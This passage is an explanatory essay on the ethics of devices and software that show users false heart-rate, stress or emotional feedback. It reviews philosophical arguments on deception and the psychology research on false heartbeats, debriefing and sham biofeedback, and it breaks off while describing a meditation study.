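# The Ethics of Showing Users False Emotional or Physiological Information

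## What false emotional feedback is and why deception needs a justification

False emotional or physiological feedback is information about a feeling or bodily state that the provider presents as accurate but knows is inaccurate. Examples include a wristband that taps out a slower pulse than the wearer's own, a game that only appears to measure the player's stress, and a phone filter that makes an angry caller sound calm.

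The technology belongs to affective computing, the branch of computing that detects, expresses or deliberately influences emotion. In much of it, a sensor measures pulse, breathing or sweat, and software turns the measurement into a sound, a vibration or a number that the person can perceive. This signal is called physiological feedback. When a trainer uses it to teach someone to control the process shown, such as by slowing their breathing, the practice is called biofeedback. People can also sense their heart and lungs from the inside, which psychologists call interoception, but few could say without counting whether their heart is beating 75 or 95 times a minute. They therefore have little to check a device's figure against.

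Unlike a false weather forecast, a false pulse reading misleads people about themselves. They act on the reading by taking a break, seeing a doctor, or deciding that they were not so upset after all.

### Deception, error, simplification and fiction

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause or sustain a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Suppose a customer already assumes that the tapping on her wrist follows her heartbeat. The device's maker knows it doesn't, but words the manual so that she keeps believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), many philosophers count this as deception because she might have lost the false belief without the maker's act.

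Lying is narrower than deception. On the traditional definition, a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Unlike deception, a lie does not have to succeed in misleading anyone. Neither definition requires the machine to have beliefs or intentions. People can lie through intermediaries that are not persons. If anyone lies in false feedback, it is the designer or the company, through the device.

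Sensor error is not false feedback in this sense, because nobody intends it. An optical sensor that slips on a runner's wrist may show a heart rate of 60 when the true rate is 96. Readings are harder to classify when the maker has no idea whether they are right. The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deception so that the deceiver need only fail to believe the claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no opinion about the state of a bridge but assures Gertrude that it is safe. The bridge is dangerous, so he deceives her. A company that sells a "stress score" it has never checked is in roughly the same position. Its score is not false feedback in the strict sense, since the company does not know it to be wrong, but it is morally close.

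Simplification is harder to classify. Someone who drags a file onto a picture of a trash can correctly believes that the file is being discarded and does not think the can is real. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* therefore stretches the word when it calls the computer desktop perhaps the most familiar deception of all. Simplification can still mislead, however. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) points out that the cues that make a chatbot easy to use, such as typing dots and sympathetic phrasing, also mislead people about it. The psychologist Roddy Cowie suggests a workable test in *Ethical issues in affective computing*. People do not much mind signs of emotion with no feeling behind them, such as those in the Mona Lisa, but they object when the signs mislead them about how a system will behave, especially if the mistake changes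 what they choose to do. By that test, it is harmless to round a pulse of 96 to 95 but not to show it as 60.

Fiction is not deception either, but for a different reason. An actor who plays a panic attack does not intend the audience to believe it is real. This holds only as long as the audience knows it is fiction. The sound of a pounding heart on a film's soundtrack would become false feedback if it were played to a viewer as the viewer's own heartbeat.

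### Whose state, and how the provider falsifies it

Feedback can misreport the user's own state, another person's, or the machine's, and which one it misreports affects who bears the risk. When an app understates its user's pulse, the same person supplies the data, holds the false belief and is supposed to benefit. When software softens an angry voice, two people are involved, and the one who hears the altered voice may not have agreed to it. Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues, in *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception* (2016), describe several such arrangements, including a system that deceives its user and a system that deceives the user's friends on the user's behalf. A machine may have no feeling to misreport. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), therefore grade systems by the human features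 they present, from none to an enduring self with emotions, and ask for a stronger justification at each step.

The method of falsification also matters. Suppose a wearer's true pulse is 96 beats per minute and the screen is labelled "your heart rate".

| What the provider does | Display at a true 96 | Display at a true 120 | Lie or framing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a fixed value | 60 | 60 | Lie |
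| Scales the reading down by 20% | 77 | 96 | Lie |
| Replays another user's recording | Whatever that person's heart did | Unrelated to the wearer | Lie |
| Shows the true number with the word "excited" in place of "stressed" | 96, "excited" | 120, "excited" | Framing, unless the provider believes that the wearer is stressed |

The scaled reading's plausibility makes it useful to the provider but also dangerous, even though it looks like the mildest of the numerical lies. It preserves the direction of every change, so a wearer who breathes slowly and watches the number fall learns something true. But if a doctor has told this wearer to stop exercising at 120, the display reaches 120 only when the heart is beating at 150. The wearer would have noticed a display stuck at 60 within minutes of starting a run.

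The replayed recording may show the correct number at some moment, if the other person's heart also happens to be beating at 96. The wearer then has a true belief about the number but a false one about where it came from. The provider has still lied, since a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery, where the man they are hunting happens to be.

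A company can deceive customers about their own hearts without lying if its device shows no words and only taps softly on the wrist. A lie requires a statement, and a statement requires conventional signs, such as words or Morse code. Tapping that resembles a pulse is closer to Kant's example of a man who packs a bag so that others will conclude he is going away. It is hard to see why the absence of a lie should comfort the customers, since they end up with the same false belief either way.

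Relabelling is the subtlest of the methods because the number is true and a quick pulse can accompany excitement as well as stress. Whether the label is a lie depends on what the provider knows. If the wearer has just reported stress in a questionnaire, "you are excited" is a lie. If the provider has only the pulse to go on, the evidence doesn't establish either label, as in the example of Michael's bridge. The provider could instead say "a pulse like this is common in excited people". Philosophers call such a sentence a palter, a truthful statement intended to mislead. In their standard example, Mary had a date with her former boyfriend Valentino last night. When her current boyfriend asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she answers, truthfully, that Valentino has been ill for a fortnight. Not every relabelling is a palter, though. A coach who says "you could try reading this as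 excitement" is offering an interpretation that the wearer can reject.

### What could be wrong with a lie that helps

Most cases in this field involve a provider who means well, or at least claims to. Kant took the severest view of such lies. His *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) responds to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who had argued that we owe the truth only to people with a right to it, and that a murderer who asks where our friend is hiding has no such right. Kant replied that truthfulness is an unconditional duty to everyone. He argued that a kind lie may wrong no particular person but still wrongs humanity in general, because it weakens trust in all statements and so in the contracts that rest on them.

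This argument is not a strong foundation. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls it woefully inadequate, traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750, and notes that Kant's essay is about the philosophy of law rather than ethics. In the 1770s, Kant had accepted untrue declarations in some extreme cases. One fake pulse will not undermine contracts in general, but it does make pulse displays less trustworthy, so a smaller version of the worry remains.

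Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, finds a better argument in another part of Kant's ethics, the rule that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. The test is whether the other person could assent to what you are doing. To assent, they must know what is happening and have some power to stop it. Suppose you ask a friend for a loan and falsely promise to repay it next week. If she knows you are lying and gives you the money anyway, she is making you a gift rather than accepting your promise. She cannot assent to your original plan because it depends on her not knowing that the promise is false.

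Almost the same reasoning applies to the wristband. A wearer who learns that the band taps 60 times a minute whatever her heart does may like it and keep it on, but she is then using it as a sort of metronome. The maker's plan was to calm her by getting her to infer "my heart is slow, so I must be calm", and that plan stops working once she knows the truth. Until then, the maker was using her inference to change how she felt. This is what Korsgaard means by saying that lying treats a person's reason as a tool, and it explains why good intentions do not answer the objection. Korsgaard does argue that one of Kant's own tests would permit a lie to a murderer who hides his purpose, because he is already a deceiver. That exception does not cover a wristband company, because its customers are not deceiving it.

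Consequentialists judge an act by the good and harm that result, so for them a lie is wrong when it does more harm than good and otherwise may be right. Pacific Standard reports on a fake bus stop outside the Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf. Patients with dementia who set out for home see the sign and wait there, and after a while someone gently invites them back in. Without the stop, some would wander into the city and set off a police search. A consequentialist can easily justify this deception, and a Kantian who condemns it has to explain why it is wrong even though it keeps patients safe.

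Healthy adults are a harder case. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard examines paternalistic lies, which are told for the good of the person deceived. Consequentialists usually explain the presumption against these lies by saying that each person is the best judge of her own good, so the liar will generally be mistaken about it. Korsgaard replies that if a person's good is a matter of discoverable fact, as consequentialists must assume, then there ought to be experts on it, and the presumption loses its support. Kantians instead say that the decision belongs to the person whose life it is, whether or not she decides well.

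False feedback challenges the consequentialist presumption because the provider may know more than the wearer. It has the sensor data, and perhaps a trial showing that slower tapping calms people. Consequentialists who object will have to point to side effects, such as the doctor's limit of 120, or to the loss of trust when the truth comes out. They might also ask how often benevolent deception helps. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025) examined this question for the external displays that self-driving cars use to signal their intentions to other road users. In its game-theoretic model, successful deception improved safety in only 40 of 484 cases (8.3%), though this proportion would not carry over to emotional feedback.

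Across seven studies with 2,260 participants, *Paternalistic lies* (2018) found that people appreciate lies that unequivocally benefit them but penalise liars who had to guess what was good for them. They doubt that such a liar means well, and they think that the lie violates their autonomy and that the liar has misjudged what they want. False feedback about feelings will often require such a guess. One nervous speaker would be glad of a falsely steady pulse reading before going on stage, while another would rather know that she is frightened so she can skip the coffee.

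### Consent, autonomy and Cowie's list

Autonomy is a person's ability to govern their life by their own reasons. Consent is agreement by someone who knows what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Paternalism is making a decision that belongs to someone else, for that person's good. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

A company that shows a customer a false heart rate of 60 to stop her worrying acts paternalistically. If it shows her a false 110 to sell her a meditation course, it doesn't even have the excuse of trying to ease her worry. The company manipulates her in both cases, because it exploits the trust people ordinarily place in instruments. Even if she ticked a box for "personalised feedback", she didn't consent to either display, because nothing in that phrase indicated that the readings might be false.

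Cowie ties deception to autonomy through "procedural independence", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's term for freedom from whatever undermines a person's capacity to reflect and decide rationally. Someone with a false picture of the options cannot choose well between them. Deception is then wrong twice over, as dishonesty and as interference with choice. Cowie's chapter ends with a list of obligations for people who work in affective computing:

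- Understand the premises behind ethical judgements, and accept that others may rationally start from different ones.
- Follow the codes on research participants and data privacy.
- Uphold the value of making people's dealings with machines more pleasant and less unpleasant.
- Build nothing that does to others what you would not want for yourself, or that users would object to if they understood it. In particular, do not deceive people or infringe their autonomy in ways that break this rule.
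- Know what your system can and cannot do, measured against the human ability it imitates.
- Help non-experts to form a realistic idea of its abilities and risks.
- Be alert to the moral weight of the terms and models you use.
- Learn the other ethical issues of the fields you enter.

Earlier in the chapter, Cowie writes without qualification that nobody should engineer a system to make people believe something false. The closing list is weaker, forbidding only deception that users would object to if they understood it, or that the builder would not accept in their place. A wristband provider could use that condition to defend false feedback, arguing that any sensible customer would approve once she saw how much calmer she was.

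Kantians will not accept the argument. On Korsgaard's account, it makes no difference whether the deceived person would have been content had she known, because she never had the chance to choose. Many practical cases depend on whether hypothetical approval is enough or actual choice is required. Providers of false feedback can nearly always claim that users would approve, but they have trouble giving users an actual choice without making the false feedback ineffective.

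### The case for benevolent deception

Interface designers have a slogan about deception, "Good design is honest", which is one of the ten principles that the German industrial designer Dieter Rams set down in the 1970s. The fullest reply to it is *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013), which the University of Michigan computer scientist Eytan Adar wrote with two researchers from Microsoft, Jaime Teevan and Desney Tan. They observe that deception is found throughout interface research and practice, and that its stigma, often deserved, has led researchers to concentrate on eliminating malicious deception and ignore the rest. They define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer.

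One model of deception, inspired by criminology, asks about motive, means and opportunity, as investigators of a crime traditionally do. These questions also apply to a false pulse reading. The motive may be to calm the wearer or to sell her something. The means might be a scaled number or a replayed recording. The opportunity comes from the gap between what the device measures and what the wearer can check for herself, which is wide for heartbeats. Asking the questions separately helps because a blameless motive does not show that the means are acceptable.

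One of their examples comes from the first electronic telephone exchanges of the 1960s, which now and then misdirected a call. The engineers let the call go through to a wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed that they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. Pacific Standard, which interviewed Adar, counts this among the relatively benign cases. It is less benign than it looks because, although the caller got a quick second try, the company kept its reputation for infallibility by letting customers blame themselves. "Benefits the user as well as the developer" is an easy standard to meet if any benefit to the user counts.

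Placebo buttons are easier to justify. Many "close door" buttons in lifts do nothing except give impatient passengers a sense of control, and hardly anyone bases a decision on them.

The example closest to false physiological feedback is a rehabilitation robot. Patients recovering from an arm injury often underestimate how far they can move. In the version Adar gives in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, a patient reached 10 degrees yesterday and reaches 10 again today, but the robot's display shows 9. He reasons that he managed 10 before, tries harder and reaches 11. Like the scaled pulse, the display shows a true bodily measurement reduced by a tenth, which leads a person to a sound inference from a false premise. This deception is about as defensible as such deceptions get, because the patient came for treatment to regain the use of his arm and the falsehood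 serves that aim.

Asked about a phone that lies about departure times to make a chronically late owner punctual, Adar thought it ethically questionable for a company to decide what kind of person the owner should be. Adar thought the deception would probably be more acceptable if the owner had chosen punctuality as a goal and the lie helped them reach it. Adar also regards transparency and honesty as generally the best option, so this position is much more modest than the phrase "benevolent deception" may suggest.

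The 2013 paper answers Rams's slogan by quoting the design researcher Gilbert Cockton, who wrote that older disciplines delivered truth and that the goal of human–computer interaction is to deliver value. That answer is too quick, because for someone who wants to know how her heart is doing, the information is valuable only if it is true. A more practical defense of Rams is that designers seldom need to lie. List Apart's *Dark Patterns* explains how the same psychological insight can serve honest or deceptive ends. For instance, people tend to stick with default settings, so a designer can make the default the safest choice for the user or the most profitable one for the business. Similarly, a robot's display could show the patient his true 10 degrees beside a target of 11. If that works as well as showing a false 9, nothing justifies the false reading. Whether it does is an empirical question,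 which anyone defending the lie should have to answer first.

Adar's condition about chosen goals can also undermine the deception, because an owner who asks the phone to show false departure times knows from then on that they are false. Adar grants this and suggests that some people might suspend disbelief and act as though the times were true. That may work for train times, but it would be odd to rely on it for a false pulse, since the whole effect is supposed to come from the wearer believing the pulse is her own.

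## False heartbeats in the psychology laboratory

In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins tested whether sounds that people take for their own heartbeat can change what they feel. Other researchers repeated and disputed the experiment for decades. Valins showed 60 male students photographs of seminude women while playing them a tape of beating sounds, which he had prepared so that the beat sped up or slowed down for some photographs and held steady for others. Some of the students believed they were hearing their own hearts, amplified. The rest heard the same tape but thought the sounds were noise.

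*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of such experiments, reports that students who believed they were hearing their own heartbeats rated photographs highest when the beat sped up, next highest when it slowed down, and lowest when it didn't change. The sounds had almost no effect on students who thought they were hearing noise. In this and related experiments, the preferences lasted for up to five weeks.

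### How a belief about the heart changes a judgement

Valins described the process as self-persuasion. Suppose the beat speeds up when the fourth photograph appears. The student thinks his own heart has reacted and looks for a cause. Only the photograph is new, so he studies it again, notices the woman's smile and gives the picture a high rating. He now has a reason of his own for liking the picture, based on something that is really there. This is an attribution account because the student attributes a supposed bodily change to something in front of him. It also explains why a slower beat raised the ratings, since a heart that slows down has reacted too.

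A later account starts from the body. In the nineteenth century, William James and Carl Lange proposed that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer argued that people can interpret the same arousal from an adrenaline injection as anger or elation, depending on the company they are in. In more recent versions, the brain compares the signals it receives from the body with those it expects, and a mismatch makes whatever the person is looking at seem more important, without a deliberate search for causes.

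Gray, Harrison and colleagues (2007), in *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, looked for this comparison in the brain. Twelve people in a scanner each rated the emotional intensity of 360 faces while hearing tones that supposedly followed their heartbeats. Some tones did, some came half a beat late, and some ran at the wrong rate. For example, a resting participant might hear tones 10% faster than their heart had just been beating during exercise. False feedback made neutral faces seem more intense, but not happy or angry ones. Participants who rated the neutral faces higher had more activity in the right anterior insula, a region involved in awareness of the body's state. The insula also responded to the late tones when the faces were neutral, even though these tones ran at the correct rate, so Gray and colleagues think that it detects mismatches.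 With only 12 participants and some active areas just five to seven image points in size, the evidence is suggestive at best.

The choice between these accounts matters ethically. On the attribution account, the student reasons from a false premise and could in principle correct his conclusion once he learned the truth. If a mismatch can make a face look more intense without any reasoning, false feedback comes closer to manipulation that bypasses judgement. No participant in the scanner noticed that the feedback was sometimes false.

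Another possible explanation is that students worked out what the experimenter wanted and complied. An earlier study had reported that the effect disappeared when viewers had only five seconds per photograph, presumably because they had no time to search it for a cause. This was good evidence for the attribution account until Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, obtained the effect with five seconds of feedback. They then tried 17 variations, including tourist slides in place of people and false information about eyeblinks in place of heartbeats. The effect often appeared where the attribution account did not predict it. In their last experiment, it appeared only among students who said that they were supposed to rate the feedback slides higher.

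If that fully explained the results, false heartbeats would change what people tell an experimenter but not what they feel. Gray and colleagues tried to guard against this by running each kind of feedback for a full minute, so that no face came with its own telltale change of rate. The effect on neutral faces remained but was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

False heartbeats may affect people even when they don't believe the heartbeat is theirs. Parkinson and Manstead (1981), in *An examination of the roles played by meaning of feedback*, showed 43 undergraduates slides of skin diseases while playing pulsed sounds, which they described either as the student's heartbeat or as electronic bleeps. The effect depended on whether the student paid attention to the sounds, not on how they were described. Stern, Botto and Herrick (1972), in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of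 False Heart Rate Feedback*, had also found the effect in men who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats but were told to listen closely. However, when Parkinson and Colgan, in *False autonomic feedback*, used a rising tone instead of a pulse and described it as a neutral sound, it changed ratings only among students told to ignore it.

In other experiments, it did matter whether people believed the signal was their own heartbeat. In a trial of the EmotionCheck wristband, for example, slow taps kept anxiety low only in wearers who believed the taps were their own pulse. Designers therefore need to test whether bleeps that users know are artificial would work as well in their device as false heartbeats.

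### How good the evidence is

Sun and colleagues searched five databases in September 2022 and found 25 studies with 1,364 participants. In 17 of the studies, the feedback neither came from the participant's body nor changed with it. Most of the rest used true feedback in at least one condition. Twenty-two of the 25 studies used heart rate. The emotions studied most often were anxiety and sexual attraction. The participants were mostly students, usually in samples of 30 to 60.

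The review concludes that physiological feedback influenced emotion in all 25 studies, which is a generous reading. Sun and colleagues rated only four studies as good, 19 as fair and two as poor. Most studies had no comparison group without feedback, so when a fast beat and a slow beat produce different ratings, it is unclear whether the fast one excited people or the slow one calmed them. One of the 25 found no significant difference in overall positive or negative feeling between five versions of a heartbeat. The review's table and text give opposite results for another.

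The 25 studies also leave out at least one clear failure. Valins and Ray had reported that people approached snakes more readily after hearing false heartbeats suggesting that they had not reacted to pictures of snakes. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes an attempt to repeat this with two further groups, one that received no treatment and one that heard a heart apparently reacting to the snakes. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. Borkovec and Glasgow, however, did find less fear of a live snake after similar feedback. The effect of false heartbeats on what people do is therefore much less certain than their effect on the ratings people give.

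The effect has also been found in women looking at men. In *Power Modulates Over-Reliance on False Cardiac Arousal When Judging Target Attractiveness*, women rated photographs of male models more highly when they heard their own supposed heartbeat speed up, and women who had been made to feel powerful relied on the false signal more than others.

#### Alarming feedback works better than calming feedback

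Across the review, signals of strong arousal consistently intensified whatever emotion the experimenters were studying, but signals of weak arousal calmed people only in some studies. *Perception of arousal in social anxiety* (Wild, Clark and colleagues, 2008) reports one of the more careful experiments, which showed the same imbalance.

Researchers recruited 72 London students, half with high social anxiety and half with low. Each student talked to a stranger for eight minutes with a fake sensor on the neck and a small vibrator taped to the chest. The vibrator buzzed nine times for everyone. Some students believed a buzz meant their arousal was rising, and others believed it meant their arousal was falling. A control group believed they were only testing whether the equipment was comfortable. Afterwards, the students rated how anxious they had felt on a scale from 0 to 8.

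| What the student thought the buzzing meant | Average anxiety, highly anxious students | Average anxiety, less anxious students |
|---|---|---|
| My arousal has risen | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Nothing | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| My arousal has fallen | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Students who thought their arousal had risen were significantly more anxious than both other groups. They also thought they had come across worse and that their anxiety was more visible, although observers did not think they looked more anxious than the rest. Students who thought their arousal had fallen reported fewer bodily sensations than the control group, but the difference in anxiety was not statistically significant. They made a better impression on the stranger and on an independent assessor, who did not know what they believed.

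These results come only from students who believed the lie. Wild and colleagues excluded ten who did not, about one in six of those told it, which left 48 in the two deceived groups. Six of the ten were studying nursing. A commercial product could not screen out sceptics, who might well include the customers who know most about hearts.

#### Feeling calmer is not the same as being calmer

An experiment by Rohrmann and colleagues raises a different worry about reassurance. Sixty men waiting to give a speech heard that their bodies were calm, heard that they were aroused and nervous, or heard nothing about their bodies. According to a review by Sun and colleagues, the reassured men reported the least anxiety, but their heart rates rose the most. The evidence for both results is weak. The difference in anxiety was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07), although Sun and colleagues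 call it significant in their text. Heart rate was the only one of four bodily measures to differ reliably (p = 0.03).

Other experiments had different results. In one, 24 students who were afraid of dentists watched a film of dental treatment, and their real hearts beat more slowly when they heard a slowing heartbeat than when they heard a quickening one. Several other teams found that false feedback had no effect on the body. If Rohrmann's result is real, though, a reassuring display could deprive someone of a useful warning by leaving them feeling calm while their heart works harder.

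False feedback may also distort people's sense of their own heartbeat. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1999), 60 men tried to count their heartbeats after seeing fast feedback, slow feedback or none. Those who had seen slow feedback counted less accurately than the others. Feedback made no difference when the men had to detect heartbeats instead of counting them. The slow feedback therefore impaired one of the few ways people can check whether a display is wrong.

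Based on the experiments, Sun and colleagues recommend feedback that follows the real heart rate and alters it only within reason, because a beat of 70 per minute is calming to someone whose heart is beating at 80 but alarming to someone at 60, and people stop believing a wildly exaggerated signal. Such feedback is in effect the scaled reading described earlier, and it carries the same danger.

Truthful feedback sometimes reduces fear too. Telch and colleagues asked 54 students with a fear of enclosed spaces to spend six five-minute periods in a small chamber. Those who heard tones matching their actual heart rates were less afraid afterwards than those who heard a steady 90 tones per minute or no tones.

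### Whether debriefing can undo the effect

Research ethics codes rely on debriefing to undo the effects of deception. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) recounts that in 1977 the psychologist Frederick Tesch mocked this faith in debriefing's "eraser function". By then, Valins had already tested whether debriefing could undo the effects of hearing false heartbeats.

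In *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions*, first published in 1974, Valins (2005) again used photographs of nude women. Male undergraduates with microphones taped to their chests heard their supposed heartbeats speed up for five photographs and stay the same for five others. Valins then told some of them that the heartbeats were fake. They accepted this, but their attitudes towards the photographs were the same as those of men who had not been told.

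Self-persuasion would explain why the preference lasted, since a student who had noticed the smile could still see it after learning that the heartbeats meant nothing. The result also counts against the theory that students were merely obliging the experimenter, because an obliging student should have dropped his preference once he was told.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, found a similar pattern in beliefs about ability. In two experiments, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their true performance, and later explained that the results had been assigned at random. Participants who had been told they did well still thought more highly of their ability at the task than those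 who had been told they did badly. Vanity cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment observers with no pride at stake, who watched both the test and the debriefing, also kept their first impressions of the person taking it.

Psychologists disagree about why false feedback still affects people after it is corrected. Many think that people explain the result to themselves and keep believing the explanation after the result is withdrawn. A student told that she is good at judging suicide notes may recall that her friends confide in her, which remains true after the researcher withdraws the score. Others stress that the feelings the feedback caused were real and cannot be retracted. Miketta describes an experiment by Sherman and Kim in which people learned pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese characters and then heard that the true meanings were neutral. They remembered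 the correction but still preferred the characters they had first learned as pleasant.

A debriefing also comes from someone who has just admitted to lying. Participants have to decide which of that person's two statements to believe, so continuing to believe part of the first is less irrational than it looks.

#### Fuller debriefings

The usual reply to these findings is that the debriefings explained too little. Ross and colleagues tried a "process" debriefing, which also explained how beliefs can persist after the evidence for them is discredited, and this generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves. In 2007, McFarland and colleagues repeated the study with another version of the debriefing. They suspected that people who hear only that their score was false start to wonder about their real score and use the false one as a starting point. So they told participants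 that the test itself did not measure any ability, which worked better than explaining the process. For false heartbeats, the equivalent would be to tell participants that the microphone recorded nothing and that a racing heart is a poor guide to attraction.

*What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2022) reports similar success with false memories. In a study of 439 people, a debriefing that named and described the specific misinformation eliminated its effect. Participants also found the experience more positive than a typical debriefing.

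But correcting a memory may be easier than repairing a mood. Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, tested McFarland's version more stringently. In five experiments, they gave students false feedback implying that they were unintelligent, or unattractive and unlikeable. They debriefed some students before measuring the effects and the rest afterwards. In the fifth experiment, with 123 students, mood averaged 4.05 among those who received no negative feedback and 3.56 among those who received it and had not yet been debriefed. It averaged 3.72 after a written debriefing, 3.61 after a spoken one, and 3.65 after a written one followed by a self-affirming essay. None of these was a statistically reliable improvement.

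Pooling four of the experiments, Miketta found that bad news lowered well-being by 0.65 standard deviations before debriefing, and that students who had received a written debriefing were still 0.55 below those who got no bad news. A direct comparison of students who had and had not been told the truth showed a small benefit from debriefing, of 0.22. A day or more later, the students given bad news still felt much worse about the experiment than the others did. Some of this may be justified resentment rather than lingering doubt about their own intelligence, because the follow-up questions were mainly about the study, the false feedback and the experimenter.

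The claim that research deception is temporary therefore holds for beliefs that a debriefing directly corrects, such as the belief that a microphone was picking up one's heartbeat. It is much less certain for what people concluded from those beliefs about a photograph, their abilities or themselves. Researchers can reduce these lasting effects by explaining exactly what was false and why its influence might persist, but they cannot promise participants that none will remain. A company whose product shows a false pulse has a larger problem, because its customers normally get no debriefing.

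## Sham biofeedback and consent to be deceived in research

Researchers may need to show people false feedback to find out whether true feedback does anything, a justification that a wristband company usually lacks. Someone who wears sensors, sits quietly for ten minutes and watches a virtual landscape grow calm will probably feel calmer afterwards. The feedback may have helped, but so may the rest, the scenery and the expectation of feeling better. To separate these causes, researchers give a second group sham biofeedback, which includes everything except the true signal and serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial.

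Medical researchers have learned to take placebo effects in biofeedback seriously. In 1997, Hunyor and colleagues found that biofeedback for high blood pressure lowered systolic pressure, but so did sham feedback. In 2010, Kapitza and colleagues found that breathing feedback did no more for chronic back pain than a signal unrelated to the patient's breathing. Affective computing researchers were slower to adopt sham controls. In 2008, Picard and Goodwin urged researchers in the field to consider placebo effects, but Sioni (2014), in *Stress Detection with Physiological Sensors for Evaluating Interactive Systems*, knew of no study that had compared an emotion-sensing system with a sham.

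### A game that pretended to read stress

Luca Chittaro and Riccardo Sioni, computer scientists at the University of Udine, made the comparison with a relaxation game, reported in *Affective computing vs. Affective placebo* (Chittaro, 2014). The player watches Andrew, an office worker trying to write a business plan. The game has no controls, and the player's only task is to relax. While the player is calm, Andrew smiles and types. As the measured stress rises, he frowns, mumbles and stops working, and at the fifth and highest level he shouts and pounds the desk. A phone on the desk rings three times in three minutes to make relaxing harder.

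Two versions of the game actually measured stress. One used only skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and moved Andrew up or down a level as the player's conductance rose or fell. The other also used heart rate and the activity of two facial muscles, and compared the readings with the player's resting baseline.

The third version was the sham. Purely random moods would have made Andrew behave implausibly, so the game took a recording from an earlier session, ran it through one of the two algorithms and started it at a random second. The random start was sensible because the phone always rang at the same moments, and a recording played from the beginning might have shown someone else's irritation just when the player was irritated too.

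Thirty-five people played all three versions, in varying order. The researchers told them that Andrew's ability to relax was strongly related to their own in every version. After each version, they rated from 1 to 7 how well his state had matched theirs and how difficult it had been to relax.

| What controlled Andrew's mood | Match with the player's state | Difficulty of relaxing |
|---|---|---|
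| Player's skin conductance | 5.00 | 3.14 |
| Four sensors on the player | 4.55 | 3.22 |
| An earlier recording | 4.30 | 3.32 |

Players rated only the skin-conductance version as matching their state significantly better than the sham. Without the sham, Chittaro and Sioni would have found no significant difference between their two algorithms and might have concluded that both worked. Even the sham scored slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so the average player mildly agreed that a recording reflected their own state. A company that tested only the four-sensor version could have reported its score of 4.55 as evidence that customers find the product accurate.

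The four-sensor version's rating did not differ significantly from the skin-conductance version's either, so the experiment leaves open whether the four-sensor version was somewhat accurate or useless. Sioni suggests that its fixed baseline made it slow. If a player relaxed for two minutes and then tensed up, the reading had to climb back past the baseline before Andrew reacted. The ratings measure only how accurate the feedback seemed. The three versions did not differ significantly in how hard players found it to relax or in how their bodies responded, though three minutes is very little time to learn to relax.

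### When true feedback helps, and when it doesn't

A decade later, Chittaro, Serafini and Vulcano (2024), in *Virtual reality experiences for breathing and relaxation training*, tested whether true feedback relaxes people. Participants wore a headset and spent 11 minutes on a virtual coast. Slow, deep breaths cleared the fog, falling skin conductance brought on night, and fireflies glowed in time with the participant's heartbeat. In the sham group, the coast responded instead to a recording of another participant's signals. The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 31, excluding the others because of a headset failure, a cough and an unannounced fire alarm test.

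Anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell from 32.31 to 24.75 among the 16 people with true feedback and from 31.93 to 28.53 among the 15 with sham feedback. Without a sham group, researchers would have credited the system with the whole drop of 7.56 points. But anxiety also fell by 3.40 points in the sham group, which suggests that nearly half of the drop came from something other than accurate feedback, perhaps the scenery or the breathing instructions. The difference between the two groups' drops was statistically significant. People with true feedback also felt more present in the virtual world and rated the feedback as more accurate (5.57 against 4.22 out of 7).

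A sham can also do harm of its own. A participant who breathes slowly, as instructed, may become frustrated when the fog thickens because it is responding to another person's earlier, faster breathing. Her frustration would then make true feedback look better than it would in a comparison with no feedback. The interviews give this concern some support. All four people who complained of having no control over the environment were in the sham group, as were all three who found it not interactive enough. The sham group also had a less favourable balance of positive over negative emotions while clearing the fog. Chittaro and colleagues had no group without feedback, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the benefit of true feedback and how much from annoyance with the sham.

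Tinga, Nyklíček and colleagues (2018), in *Respiratory Biofeedback Does Not Facilitate Lowering Arousal in Meditation Through Virtual Reality*, included a sham-feedback group. They first stressed 60 students by having them count backwards from 1,000 in steps of 13. The students then meditated in a headset for almost six minutes. A third of them saw a white cloud that approached as they breathed in and withdrew as they breathed out. Another third, the sham group, saw a cloud that approached for three seconds and withdrew for three seconds however they breathed. The rest saw a plain blue background.

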